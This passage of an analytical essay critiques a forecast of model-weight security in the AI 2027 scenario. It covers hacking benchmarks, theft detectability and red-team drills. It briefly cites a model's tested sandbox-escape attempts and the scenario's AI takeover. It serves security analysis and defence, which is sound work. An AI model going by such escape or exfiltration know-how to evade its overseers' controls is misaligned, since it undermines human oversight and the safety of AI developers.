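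Either way, most of the growth comes from an assumption about AI research and very little from measured hacking. The 200,000 hours at the end of 2027 are about a century of full-time work for a team of five, and 8,000 times the length of the longest Cybench puzzle. The multiplier could also arrive late. In the scenario, AI takes over coding from humans in March 2027. Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both new medians are still at least a year later than the scenario's date. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

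A slower multiplier would delay the superhuman hackers in *AI 2027*, but probably not the theft. China is the attacker, so the relevant AI is DeepCent's, which has a horizon of only two hours in December 2026 and ten hours in April 2027. China succeeds because its intelligence services have spent years infiltrating OpenBrain and can use an employee's legitimate access, which hacking benchmarks don't measure.

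Dean separately estimates the number of such insiders in a forecast about the theft of research secrets. In the forecast, OpenBrain has 2,000 employees with access to its most important secrets in December 2026, and 20 of them are leaking to China. By August 2027 it has cut the group to 200, with one spy left. The January 2025 poll put the chance of at least one foreign spy or coerced person among 200 top researchers in a US government project at 51%. If each person's risk were independent, that would imply a risk of about 0.36% per person, which is fairly close to Dean's 0.5% for August, although the poll's respondents were guessing too. Dean's insider estimate is arguably more relevant to the theft of weights than the hacking horizon is.

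### No formula connects hacking skill to security

Dean bases the WSL path on incentives, employee access, government help and the time needed to build defences. AI hacking appears only as a general consideration, as when Dean says that WSL5 takes about 12 months "even with AIs reaching superhuman cybersecurity capabilities". The forecast contains no formula for calculating the security levels from the hacking horizons, and no estimate of, for example, how much harder an AI with a 400-hour horizon makes it to reach WSL4.

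Between December 2026 and December 2027, DeepCent's hacking horizon grows from two hours to 4,000 hours. In the same year, OpenBrain goes from stopping criminal gangs to stopping the best operations of the strongest states. This could happen if OpenBrain's defensive AI improved even faster. OpenBrain's own horizon is 50 times DeepCent's by then, but Dean doesn't work out whether that advantage is enough.

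The forecast treats sabotage more explicitly than theft. Respondents to the January 2025 poll estimated how large an advantage in hacking horizon the United States would need to slow Chinese AI research by a given amount. Dean compares their answer, roughly 10 to 50 times, with the projected horizons. No poll covered the hacking horizon that would let human thieves defeat WSL3 or WSL4.

An error in the Cybench extrapolation therefore doesn't automatically change any of OpenBrain's security levels. Likewise, if AI hacking develops exactly as Dean predicted, that would be only weak evidence about whether companies will reach WSL5 in 2027. Disputing the WSL path requires arguments about money, politics and building times.

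### Mistakes in the transfer rates

The rate a thief needs is the file size divided by two months. For the 4 TB model of December 2025, that is 2 TB a month, but Dean's table lists 1 TB. For the 8 TB model of December 2026, it is 4 TB a month, but the table lists 2.5 TB. At the listed rates, the first theft would take four months and the second just over three. The three rates for 2027 are correct. The rate for December 2024 is correct for a 1 TB file, but the second version of the table lists the file as 2 TB with the same rate.

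Dean also says that stealing 1 KB of secrets a month needs about a million times less bandwidth than stealing 2 TB of weights a month. The correct factor is two billion.

These mistakes make little difference to the conclusions because the security levels aren't calculated from the rates, but they do suggest that nobody checked the tables carefully. The rates are also based on a thief taking the weights at 8 bits per parameter. A 4-bit copy would halve the rates, and the stronger compression that Brown and colleagues tested would reduce them further.

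The story is harder to reconcile with the forecast. In *AI 2027*, attackers copy about 3 TB of weights from OpenBrain in under two hours. Dean's figures for early 2027 are 8 to 10 TB of weights and a two-month limit for exfiltrating them. Moving 8 TB in two months takes about 1.5 megabytes a second, while the theft in the story runs at more than 400. By then OpenBrain has supposedly reached WSL3 by restricting its high-bandwidth connections, so either the restrictions were extremely loose or the attackers got around them. RAND's example limit for SL4 would have made this particular theft impossible.

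### What changes if the assumptions change

Dean doesn't publish a sensitivity test, but the table of levels is enough for a rough one. One change delays investment so that OpenBrain reaches each level a year later than forecast. The other makes every attacker one class stronger, which lowers OpenBrain's effective security by one level. A criminal gang, for example, can then do what only an OC4 operation could do before. The delayed levels for April and August 2027 are estimates based on steady progress between Dean's figures for December 2025 and December 2026.

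| Date | Dean's path | Investment a year later | Attackers one class stronger | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| April 2027 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| August 2027 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| December 2027 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

None of the changes removes the Chinese theft in early 2027 from the forecast. OpenBrain would need WSL5 to be reliably safe from a top-priority operation, and it is far below that in all four columns. To prevent the theft, it would have had to begin its final round of security improvements about a year earlier, before any theft had prompted them. This conclusion assumes that China makes a serious attempt.

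On Dean's path, OpenBrain reaches at least WSL3 by the end of 2026, which means it can stop criminal gangs and its own disloyal employees, and it reaches WSL5 by the end of 2027. Either change is enough to overturn both conclusions.

At first, stronger attackers reduce OpenBrain's security more than late investment does. By August 2027 the delay has the larger effect, because Dean's path rises so steeply that year. At the end of 2027, a year's delay lowers security by 1.7 levels, compared with one level for stronger attackers. These results show that the forecast's most reassuring claim, WSL5 in December 2027, depends heavily on how quickly people decide to spend money. The exact figures mean little, though, since the step from WSL4 to WSL5 is surely much harder than the step from WSL1 to WSL2.

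The test also treats the two inputs as independent, but the forecast links them. If investment is late but China still steals Agent-2 in February 2027, the government would presumably still step in. If OpenBrain starts at 2.7 instead of 3.3 in December 2026 and improves at the same monthly pace, it reaches WSL5 in about 16 months, in April 2028, which is four months late rather than twelve.

Stronger attackers might also prompt earlier investment in security. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, predicts in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI hacking will scare people before AI-enabled biological weapons do, and that governments will then come under intense pressure to act. If a gang stole a leading model in 2026, companies and officials might start working toward WSL5 earlier than Dean assumed. Stronger attackers could therefore make weights less safe for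 a year or two and safer after that.

The length of the climb could matter more than any change in the table. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development, so a climb that began in December 2026 would end in December 2031. That estimate dates from early 2024, before some of the work began, and it probably didn't assume a top-priority government effort with very capable AI to help. However, the preparation that Thiergart and colleagues want companies to start now would still take time. AI could speed up the design of a shielded building or a secure chip, but workers would still have to construct the building and a factory would still have to make the chip. A 12-month climb seems plausible for a company that has already done this preparation, but Dean doesn't describe OpenBrain doing any.

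### Critics and defenders

Some critics think Dean expects too much investment. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, a research institute known for its pessimism about AI, predicts worse information security than in the scenario and less "waking up" to the danger. This amounts to a delay like the one in the table, perhaps a permanent one. After publication, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the narrower criticism that Dean has DeepCent reach WSL3 in late 2026, although in the story its security hardens only after its researchers move to an isolated site in early 2027. Dean agreed that the later date was more consistent but left the figures unchanged because the gap was small.

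Other critics think the scenario underrates defence. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely improves. He believes cybersecurity will strongly favour defenders in the end. If good bug-finding AI is widely available, developers can use it to find the flaws in their code before they release it, and attackers will have few left to exploit.

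Buterin expects some flaws to remain, because people's intentions are hard to specify exactly and because companies won't perfect software that matters little for security, but thinks neither reason applies to the most critical systems. If millions of superintelligent AIs can't write secure code for those systems, they are much less powerful than the scenario assumes. This is a good argument against assuming that AI helps only attackers. Buterin's main evidence about the present is weaker. It is a chart of falling bug rates, compiled by an AI research tool, that covers only code whose developers used the best security techniques. Buterin also admits to being more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts.

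The argument applies better to the story's later events, in which an AI overpowers humanity, than to Dean's forecast of weight theft. Dean also expects AI to patch bugs and invent defences, and tentatively expects cyber conflict between the two countries to come close to favouring defence during 2028. Dean and Buterin therefore largely agree about where cybersecurity is heading, but the theft happens before defence gains that advantage. Flawless software alone would not have stopped the theft of Agent-2, because the attackers use an employee's legitimate access. They also exploit a weakness in the chips' protection, the kind of flaw that Buterin hopes verified hardware would remove.

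OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window" in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary, whereas Buterin expects attackers to do well at first and defenders to win later. OpenAI has a commercial interest in companies adopting AI for defence quickly, but its account could still be right if defenders get the best models months before attackers do. If OpenAI is right, a company that waits until 2027 to improve its security will have missed the easiest time to do so.

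Another objection to the scenario is that China steals OpenBrain's best model only once. By May 2027 American officials in the story are satisfied that the weights are secure for now, but Dean's path puts OpenBrain at only about WSL4, a level that isn't meant to stop another top-priority operation. OpenBrain stays below WSL5 for ten months after the theft, long enough for five consecutive two-month attempts. A defender of the scenario could reply that China has already used up its best access, that the Americans are now watching for another attempt, and that by August DeepCent is only two months behind and has less to gain from another theft. These reasonable points make a second theft less likely, but not unlikely, and some Chinese officials in the story propose trying again.

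Alexander defends the whole project by pointing to its supplements, including the security forecast, which he says turn it from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". The defence is fair on openness, since Dean published the definitions, the poll results, the raw tables and the reasons for departing from the polls, and critics can find the mistakes only because they can check the numbers. But the research behind the two halves is uneven. The hacking forecast at least starts from a measured benchmark, while the path to WSL5 relies on one person's judgement, two small polls and a story about how governments would react.

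## Can forecasts about weight theft be tested?

Dean forecasts that China will steal the leading American company's best model in February 2027. If no theft has been reported by March, the forecast could still be right, because the company may not have noticed the theft or may be keeping it quiet. Most predictions about AI are easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted benchmark scores, company revenues and other results for the end of 2025. None of the questions was about stolen weights, and public information settled all but one of them.

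### Why a theft can leave no trace

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and working as before. The remaining evidence is indirect, such as records of an unusual login or a rise in network traffic, and companies often delete those records after some months to save storage. Investigators who first suspect a theft a year later may have little left to examine.

The thief might reveal the theft by using the model. If a rival suddenly released a very similar model, people would be suspicious, but the rival could have built it by distillation. eSecurity Planet describes large distillation campaigns, so a close imitation is weak evidence that the weights were stolen. An intelligence service that ran the model only for its own analysts would release nothing to compare with the original.

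Both sides also have reasons to stay silent. A company that announces a theft risks lawsuits and may lose customers and investors. The thief doesn't want the victim to close the route it used or look for any insider who helped. A government that learns of the theft by spying may also keep quiet to protect its source. Respondents to the January 2025 poll that Dean used gave the US government slightly less than even odds of learning of a theft within a month, and the public's chances are presumably lower.

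### How long past intrusions stayed hidden

Four well-known intrusions, which US officials or the victims linked to China or Russia, give an idea of the delays.

| Intrusion | Attackers got in | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora, against Google and at least 20 other companies | Around mid-2009 | Mid-December 2009 | 12 January 2010 |
| US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which held security clearance files | 7 May 2014 | 15 April 2015 | 4 June 2015 |
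| SolarWinds, whose software many companies and agencies used to manage their networks | September 2019 at the latest | December 2020 | 13 December 2020 |
| Microsoft's signing key, which let hackers forge logins to email accounts | 15 May 2023 for the email; unknown for the key | 15–16 June 2023 | 11 July 2023 |

Suppose a forecaster had correctly predicted the year of each of the four break-ins, and a judge had marked each prediction on 31 December of that year. The judge would have marked three of them wrong, because Google had found its intruders but hadn't announced it, and OPM and SolarWinds didn't yet know about theirs.

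The OPM case also shows that an agency can remove one intruder without noticing another. In March 2014 the agency learned of an intruder, watched them for two months, and then removed them. According to a 2016 report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, a second intruder had already got in with a contractor's login details and stayed for another 11 months. An official asked in June 2014 whether the agency had dealt with the problem could have said yes in good faith.

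Russian hackers tampered with software updates that SolarWinds sent to its customers, and up to 18,000 customers installed one. The victims included US government departments with experienced security staff. After someone registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account at the security firm FireEye, the firm investigated a break-in to its own network and uncovered the operation.

The Microsoft case is probably the closest to a theft of weights, because the hackers copied a secret key and left the original in place. The US State Department noticed odd activity in its email logs and told Microsoft. In 2024 the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Investigators found out about the theft only because the hackers used the key on other people's systems. Someone who steals a model can run it on their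 own machines, where the victim has no logs.

Weights are much larger than a key, so stealing them should create more traffic to notice, and the delay before discovery could be shorter. However, the four cases in the table were all eventually discovered. Intrusions that are still secret can't appear there, so any average delay calculated from known cases will be too short.

### Why counts of detected attacks mislead

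The same problem affects attempts to judge attackers by counting incidents. Suppose criminals run 100 operations against AI companies in a year and states run 20. If the companies detect 80 of the criminal operations and only two of the state ones, states will account for about 2% of the 82 recorded attacks, although they carried out 17% of all the operations.

The records can also make states look less competent than they are, because failed attempts often set off alarms that successful ones avoid. Suppose half of a state's 20 operations succeed, and the companies notice eight of the ten failures but only one of the ten successes. They would count one theft in nine attempts, a success rate of 11%, when the real rate is 50%. Better detection would help, but the most skilled attackers would probably still be the last to be detected.

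### What a quiet year is worth

A year without news of a theft is still some evidence that none happened, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, shows how much. Suppose that at the start of a year there is a 50% chance that someone will steal a leading model's weights that year, and a 30% chance that a theft would become public by the end of that year. Out of 100 such years, 50 would include a theft, and the public would find out about 15 of those thefts. The other 50 years would have no theft and no news. That makes 85 years without news, 35 of which would include a theft. A year without news therefore lowers the probability of a theft only from 50% to about 41%.

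If 90% of thefts became public within a year, only five of the 50 thefts would remain hidden. The probability would then fall to five in 55, or about 9%. In general, with a prior probability *q* and a chance of disclosure *d*,

chance of theft after a quiet year = *q*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *qd*)

The table adds two forecasters who start further apart. It assumes that nobody falsely reports a theft.

| Chance of theft before the year | After a quiet year, if *d* = 30% | After a quiet year, if *d* = 90% |
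|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% |
| 80% | 74% | 29% |

If 30% of thefts are disclosed, a year with no reported theft barely narrows the gap between the optimist, who started at 20%, and the pessimist, who started at 80%. The optimist had given such a year a 94% probability and the pessimist 76%, so it supports the optimist's view by a factor of only about 1.2. If 90% of thefts are disclosed, the factor is almost 3. Their dispute is therefore hard to settle until they agree on how often thefts come to light, and there is no good data on that.

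Waiting longer lowers the probability of a hidden theft only slowly. If 30% of the thefts that were still hidden came to light every year, it would take seven years without a discovery to bring the probability from 50% to below 10%. It may take even longer, because a theft that stays hidden for the first year is probably well concealed.

This problem also affects prediction markets. On the prediction site Manifold, people bet play money on whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will disclose before 2027 that someone stole its secret weights in a cyberattack. In May 2026, the price implied a 41% chance of such an announcement. If only 30% of thefts were announced in time, that would imply a 137% chance of theft, which is impossible. Either the traders expected companies to be far more open than that, or the price was a poor estimate. The second explanation is quite plausible, since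 a single bet of 78 units of play money moved the price by almost four percentage points. The trader who made that bet put the chance of an announcement at 18%, which would imply a 60% chance of theft on the same assumption.

The market's rules are usefully clear about what counts, but they exclude many cases. A theft from xAI wouldn't count, and neither would a theft announced by the US government if the company itself said nothing. It is also debatable whether an employee walking out with a disk would count as a "cyberattack".

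### Untested levels and moving defences

Some forecasts would remain untested even if forecasters knew everything about every theft, because RAND's security levels describe what would happen if a certain class of attacker tried to steal the weights. If no state mounts a top-priority operation against a company in 2027, nobody can tell from that year's events whether the company was at SL3 or SL5. If a state does mount one and succeeds, that wouldn't refute a claim to be at SL3, because SL3 offers no assurance against such an operation. To use a theft as evidence, a forecaster has to know who did it and how much effort it took, which victims often can't find out.

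The defences also change over the forecast period. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain rises from WSL 3.3 to WSL 5 during 2027, so a theft in February and one in November would test different claims. Long intrusions add to the problem, because if spies got into a company at SL2 and copied the weights after it reached SL3, it would be unclear which defences had failed.

A warning can also prompt the investment that prevents the theft. In 2024 RAND called for investments "starting today" in case AI became much more capable within a few years. If companies had followed the advice and nobody had then stolen their weights, that could have meant either that the warning was exaggerated or that it had worked.

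The forecaster can avoid this by giving a separate probability for each level of investment. For example, a forecast might put the chance of theft at 60% if companies keep their present defences and at 20% if they build SL4. If they build SL4, only the 20% can be tested directly, because the condition for the 60% wasn't met.

### How AI 2027 has fared so far

Dean's predictions about hacking puzzles have been fairly accurate. The table compares the predicted scores on Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles, with published results.

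| Predicted for | Dean's prediction | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80% | 82% at the end of 2025, from Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | 100% | 100% of the 35 puzzles tested, in April 2026, from Anthropic |

The median forecast in the Epoch AI survey was only 62% for the end of 2025, so Dean did much better than the typical respondent. Epoch AI suggests that some people guessed too low because they didn't extend the existing trend, and others because they thought AI companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores, which would attract scrutiny. The companies did report them, but that is little reason to expect them to be as open about thefts, which are far more embarrassing than high scores.

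The published results don't exactly match the conditions of Dean's predictions, which were for internal models with ten attempts at each puzzle. Companies may have had better models in December 2025 than the public knew about, and extra attempts would have raised the scores, so 80% was probably a little low.

Anthropic's result comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every puzzle it was tested on in all ten trials and so didn't need Dean's extra attempts. Anthropic left out five puzzles for technical reasons. If the model had failed all five, it would have scored 87.5%. It would more likely have solved most or all of them, in which case the 2026 prediction came true about eight months early.

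These successes test only the capability half of the forecast, because Dean has no formula that turns hacking scores into security levels. Reviews of the scenario as a whole provide little evidence about the other half. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Combining the measures by category gave 58% to 66%. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the group trusted these figures less because seven of the 15 were about computing power. The published text does not grade weight security.

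The AI Futures Project raised the estimate to 70–90% in August 2026, and this time it discussed security. In the scenario, OpenBrain was at SL3 by then. The reviewers thought Anthropic and OpenAI didn't deserve that label because neither was yet secure against current AI agents, though they added that weight security alone might look better. Their doubt was about AI agents rather than human thieves, so it doesn't settle whether a criminal gang or a disloyal employee could have stolen either company's weights. The AI Futures Project had listed no later grading by 24 November 2026.

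Applying the overall pace to Dean's security levels may not fill the gap, because that pace comes from measures such as revenue and benchmark scores. A company's security could improve much more slowly than its revenue grows, or faster if a scare persuaded the board to spend more. If security did follow the overall pace, it would be at roughly WSL 3 in December 2026. That is 20 months after the scenario came out, and at 75% of the predicted pace, 20 months covers 15 months of the story, up to July 2026.

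The August review does contain one useful test of an investment assumption, and it didn't require knowing about any theft. Dean expected China to start merging its AI companies into a single project around mid-2026, which was a main reason he forecast that DeepCent's security would improve rapidly. The reviewers wrote that they would probably have heard if China had done so, and that in general it seemed not to have happened. DeepCent's real counterparts may have improved their security for some other reason, but Dean's reason appears to have been wrong, or at least early.

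### What a security test can prove

A company can test its security without waiting for a real theft by hiring people to try to steal the weights. If the testers succeed, the weights aren't safe from them or from anyone stronger who starts with the same access. If they fail, the result supports the company's claim that its weights are safe, but only against attackers no stronger than the testers. A failed attempt by an OC3 team suggests that most gangs would probably fail too, but it is almost no evidence that an intelligence service would.

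If a test team with OC4 resources steals the weights, the company may still be safe from less capable OC3 attackers. Similarly, testers who start with an administrator's account can show that the company is vulnerable to a disloyal administrator, but an outsider would first have to get such an account. A test report therefore needs to state the team's size, budget, time, starting access and forbidden methods.

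The number of tests matters as well, because Dean's levels require a 95% chance of stopping an operation. If *n* independent operations all fail, the highest chance of success that remains compatible with the results, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ *n*)

| Failed operations, with no successes | Highest compatible chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

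Confirming a 95% claim by testing alone would therefore take 59 failed operations. At RAND's maximum budgets, that would cost $59 million for OC3, $590 million for OC4 and $59 billion for OC5. The operations would also have to be independent, which 59 attempts by one team would not be. No company will do this, so a claim of 95% protection against a state has to rest mostly on arguments about how the system works. Tests can show much more cheaply that such an argument is wrong. If the claim were true, attackers would succeed in a single test only 1 time in 20, and in both of two independent tests only 1 time in 400.

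Test results also go out of date. Anthropic reported that, in outside testing in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't finish an attack on a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated test computer). Anthropic called the results a lower bound because the model was still improving when it reached its token limit. Less than eight months later, OpenAI's models had broken through AISI's hardest simulated network. A company that passed a test in April would have had to repeat it by December to know whether it would still pass.

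An exfiltration drill tests the last stage of a theft. The company stores a dummy file as large as the real weights, gives the testers control of a server that can read it, and measures how much they can send out before somebody notices. The file should contain random data so the testers can't compress it. They can calculate separately how long a compressed copy of the real weights would take to send.

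Such a drill could estimate the defender's daily chance of noticing the theft, which Brown and colleagues had to assume. But short drills can't measure small chances well. If the daily chance were 10%, testers would have only a 4% chance of going unnoticed for 30 days, so a month without an alarm would be good evidence that the true figure is lower. At 1% they would go unnoticed 74% of the time, and at 0.1% they would do so 97% of the time, so a 30-day drill can't distinguish between these two. A 300-day drill could, since the chances of going unnoticed would then be 5% and 74%. Ten 30-day drills would work about as well if the company ran them under different conditions.

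Insiders are harder to imitate. A company can ask a trusted researcher to try to copy a dummy file with ordinary permissions, or to see whether a colleague will approve a false request. It can also have someone pose as a recruiter for a foreign company and offer staff money, though this could damage trust and would need legal advice. In that test, the number of people who report the offer matters as much as the number who accept. Suppose 5% of staff would accept, 50% would report it and the rest would ignore it. A spy who keeps asking until someone accepts or reports the offer succeeds about 9% of the time (5 ÷ 55). If only 10% would report it, the spy succeeds about 33% of the time (5 ÷ 15). None of these tests can imitate a threat to someone's family, or an agent who has worked at the company for six years.

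Audits are better suited to checking the part of a forecast about what security a company will invest in than the part about which attackers that security will stop. An auditor can count the copies of the weights, inspect the cable that limits outgoing data and check who can approve exceptions. The auditor can then publish a short verdict on whether the company built what it promised, without the details a thief would want. To judge whether those measures would stop a particular attacker, the auditor needs attack tests or an argument based on the design.

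Delayed disclosure could make a lack of reported thefts better evidence that none occurred. A law could require companies to report any suspected theft to a regulator in confidence, and the regulator could publish the number of confirmed cases two years later, when the information would be less useful to attackers. If this raised the chance that a theft is disclosed from 30% to 90%, someone who initially thought a theft was 50% likely would lower that estimate to 9% after seeing no disclosure, instead of 41%. The rule would not reveal thefts that companies never noticed, so it would work best alongside drills that measure how often they detect theft.

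### A forecast that somebody could score

Dean's forecast puts the leading US company at WSL 3.3 in December 2026. As it stands, that is nearly impossible to mark. The company is fictional, the decimal has no definition, and no person or organisation has the job of deciding whether the prediction came true. A version that somebody could score might consist of three forecasts, moved a year later so that they are still open:

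1. By 31 December 2027, an outside auditor will publicly confirm that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI has two defences around every full copy of its most capable model: a hardware limit on outgoing data of 5% of the weights' size a month, and a rule that no one person can copy the weights alone. Probability: 20%.
2. If a company has both defences by that date, ten professional testers with $1 million, six months and an ordinary researcher's account will fail to get a complete dummy file out. The auditor will publish the result by 31 December 2028. Probability: 85%.
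3. By 31 December 2029, one of the three companies or the US government will publicly confirm that a human attacker obtained a full copy of one of those companies' secret weights during 2027. Probability: 5%.

The probabilities are only examples. The 5% limit comes from Dean's two-month period and from RAND's advice to assume that a thief can shrink the file to a tenth of its size. At 5% of the original size a month, a thief would need exactly two months to send out a copy that small.

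The first forecast is about investment and the second is about capability. Multiplying them gives a 17% chance that at least one company builds the defences and passes the test, assuming that only one company qualifies and agrees to a test. If no company passes, separate forecasts let readers tell whether companies refused to spend the money or attackers were stronger than expected, which the 17% alone would not. Each forecast can be scored with the Brier score, a common measure that squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The 20% forecast would score 0.04 if no company builds the defences and 0.64 if at least one does.

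In the first case the second forecast is void, because its condition was never met. This would be a pity, since the second forecast is about whether the defences work. A government or research group could still test it by building the same defences around a dummy file on its own network. The result would be less convincing than one from a real AI company, where thousands of people need to get work done, but better than no result.

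The third forecast allows two more years for a theft to become public, because the OPM and SolarWinds intrusions each took more than a year to do so. If nobody has confirmed a theft by the end of 2029, the correct answer is "no confirmation". Estimating the probability of theft from that answer also requires an estimate of how often thefts become public.

The source meant to settle a forecast can disappear. The Epoch AI survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI then removed that category from its framework, so the question could not be answered. A forecast that depends on an auditor's statement should therefore include a rule for what happens if the auditor publishes nothing. For the first forecast, it is reasonable to count silence as a "no", because a company that has paid for the defences has good reason to let somebody confirm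 they work. The second should be left unresolved, because a company that failed the test would have the most to gain from not publishing the result.
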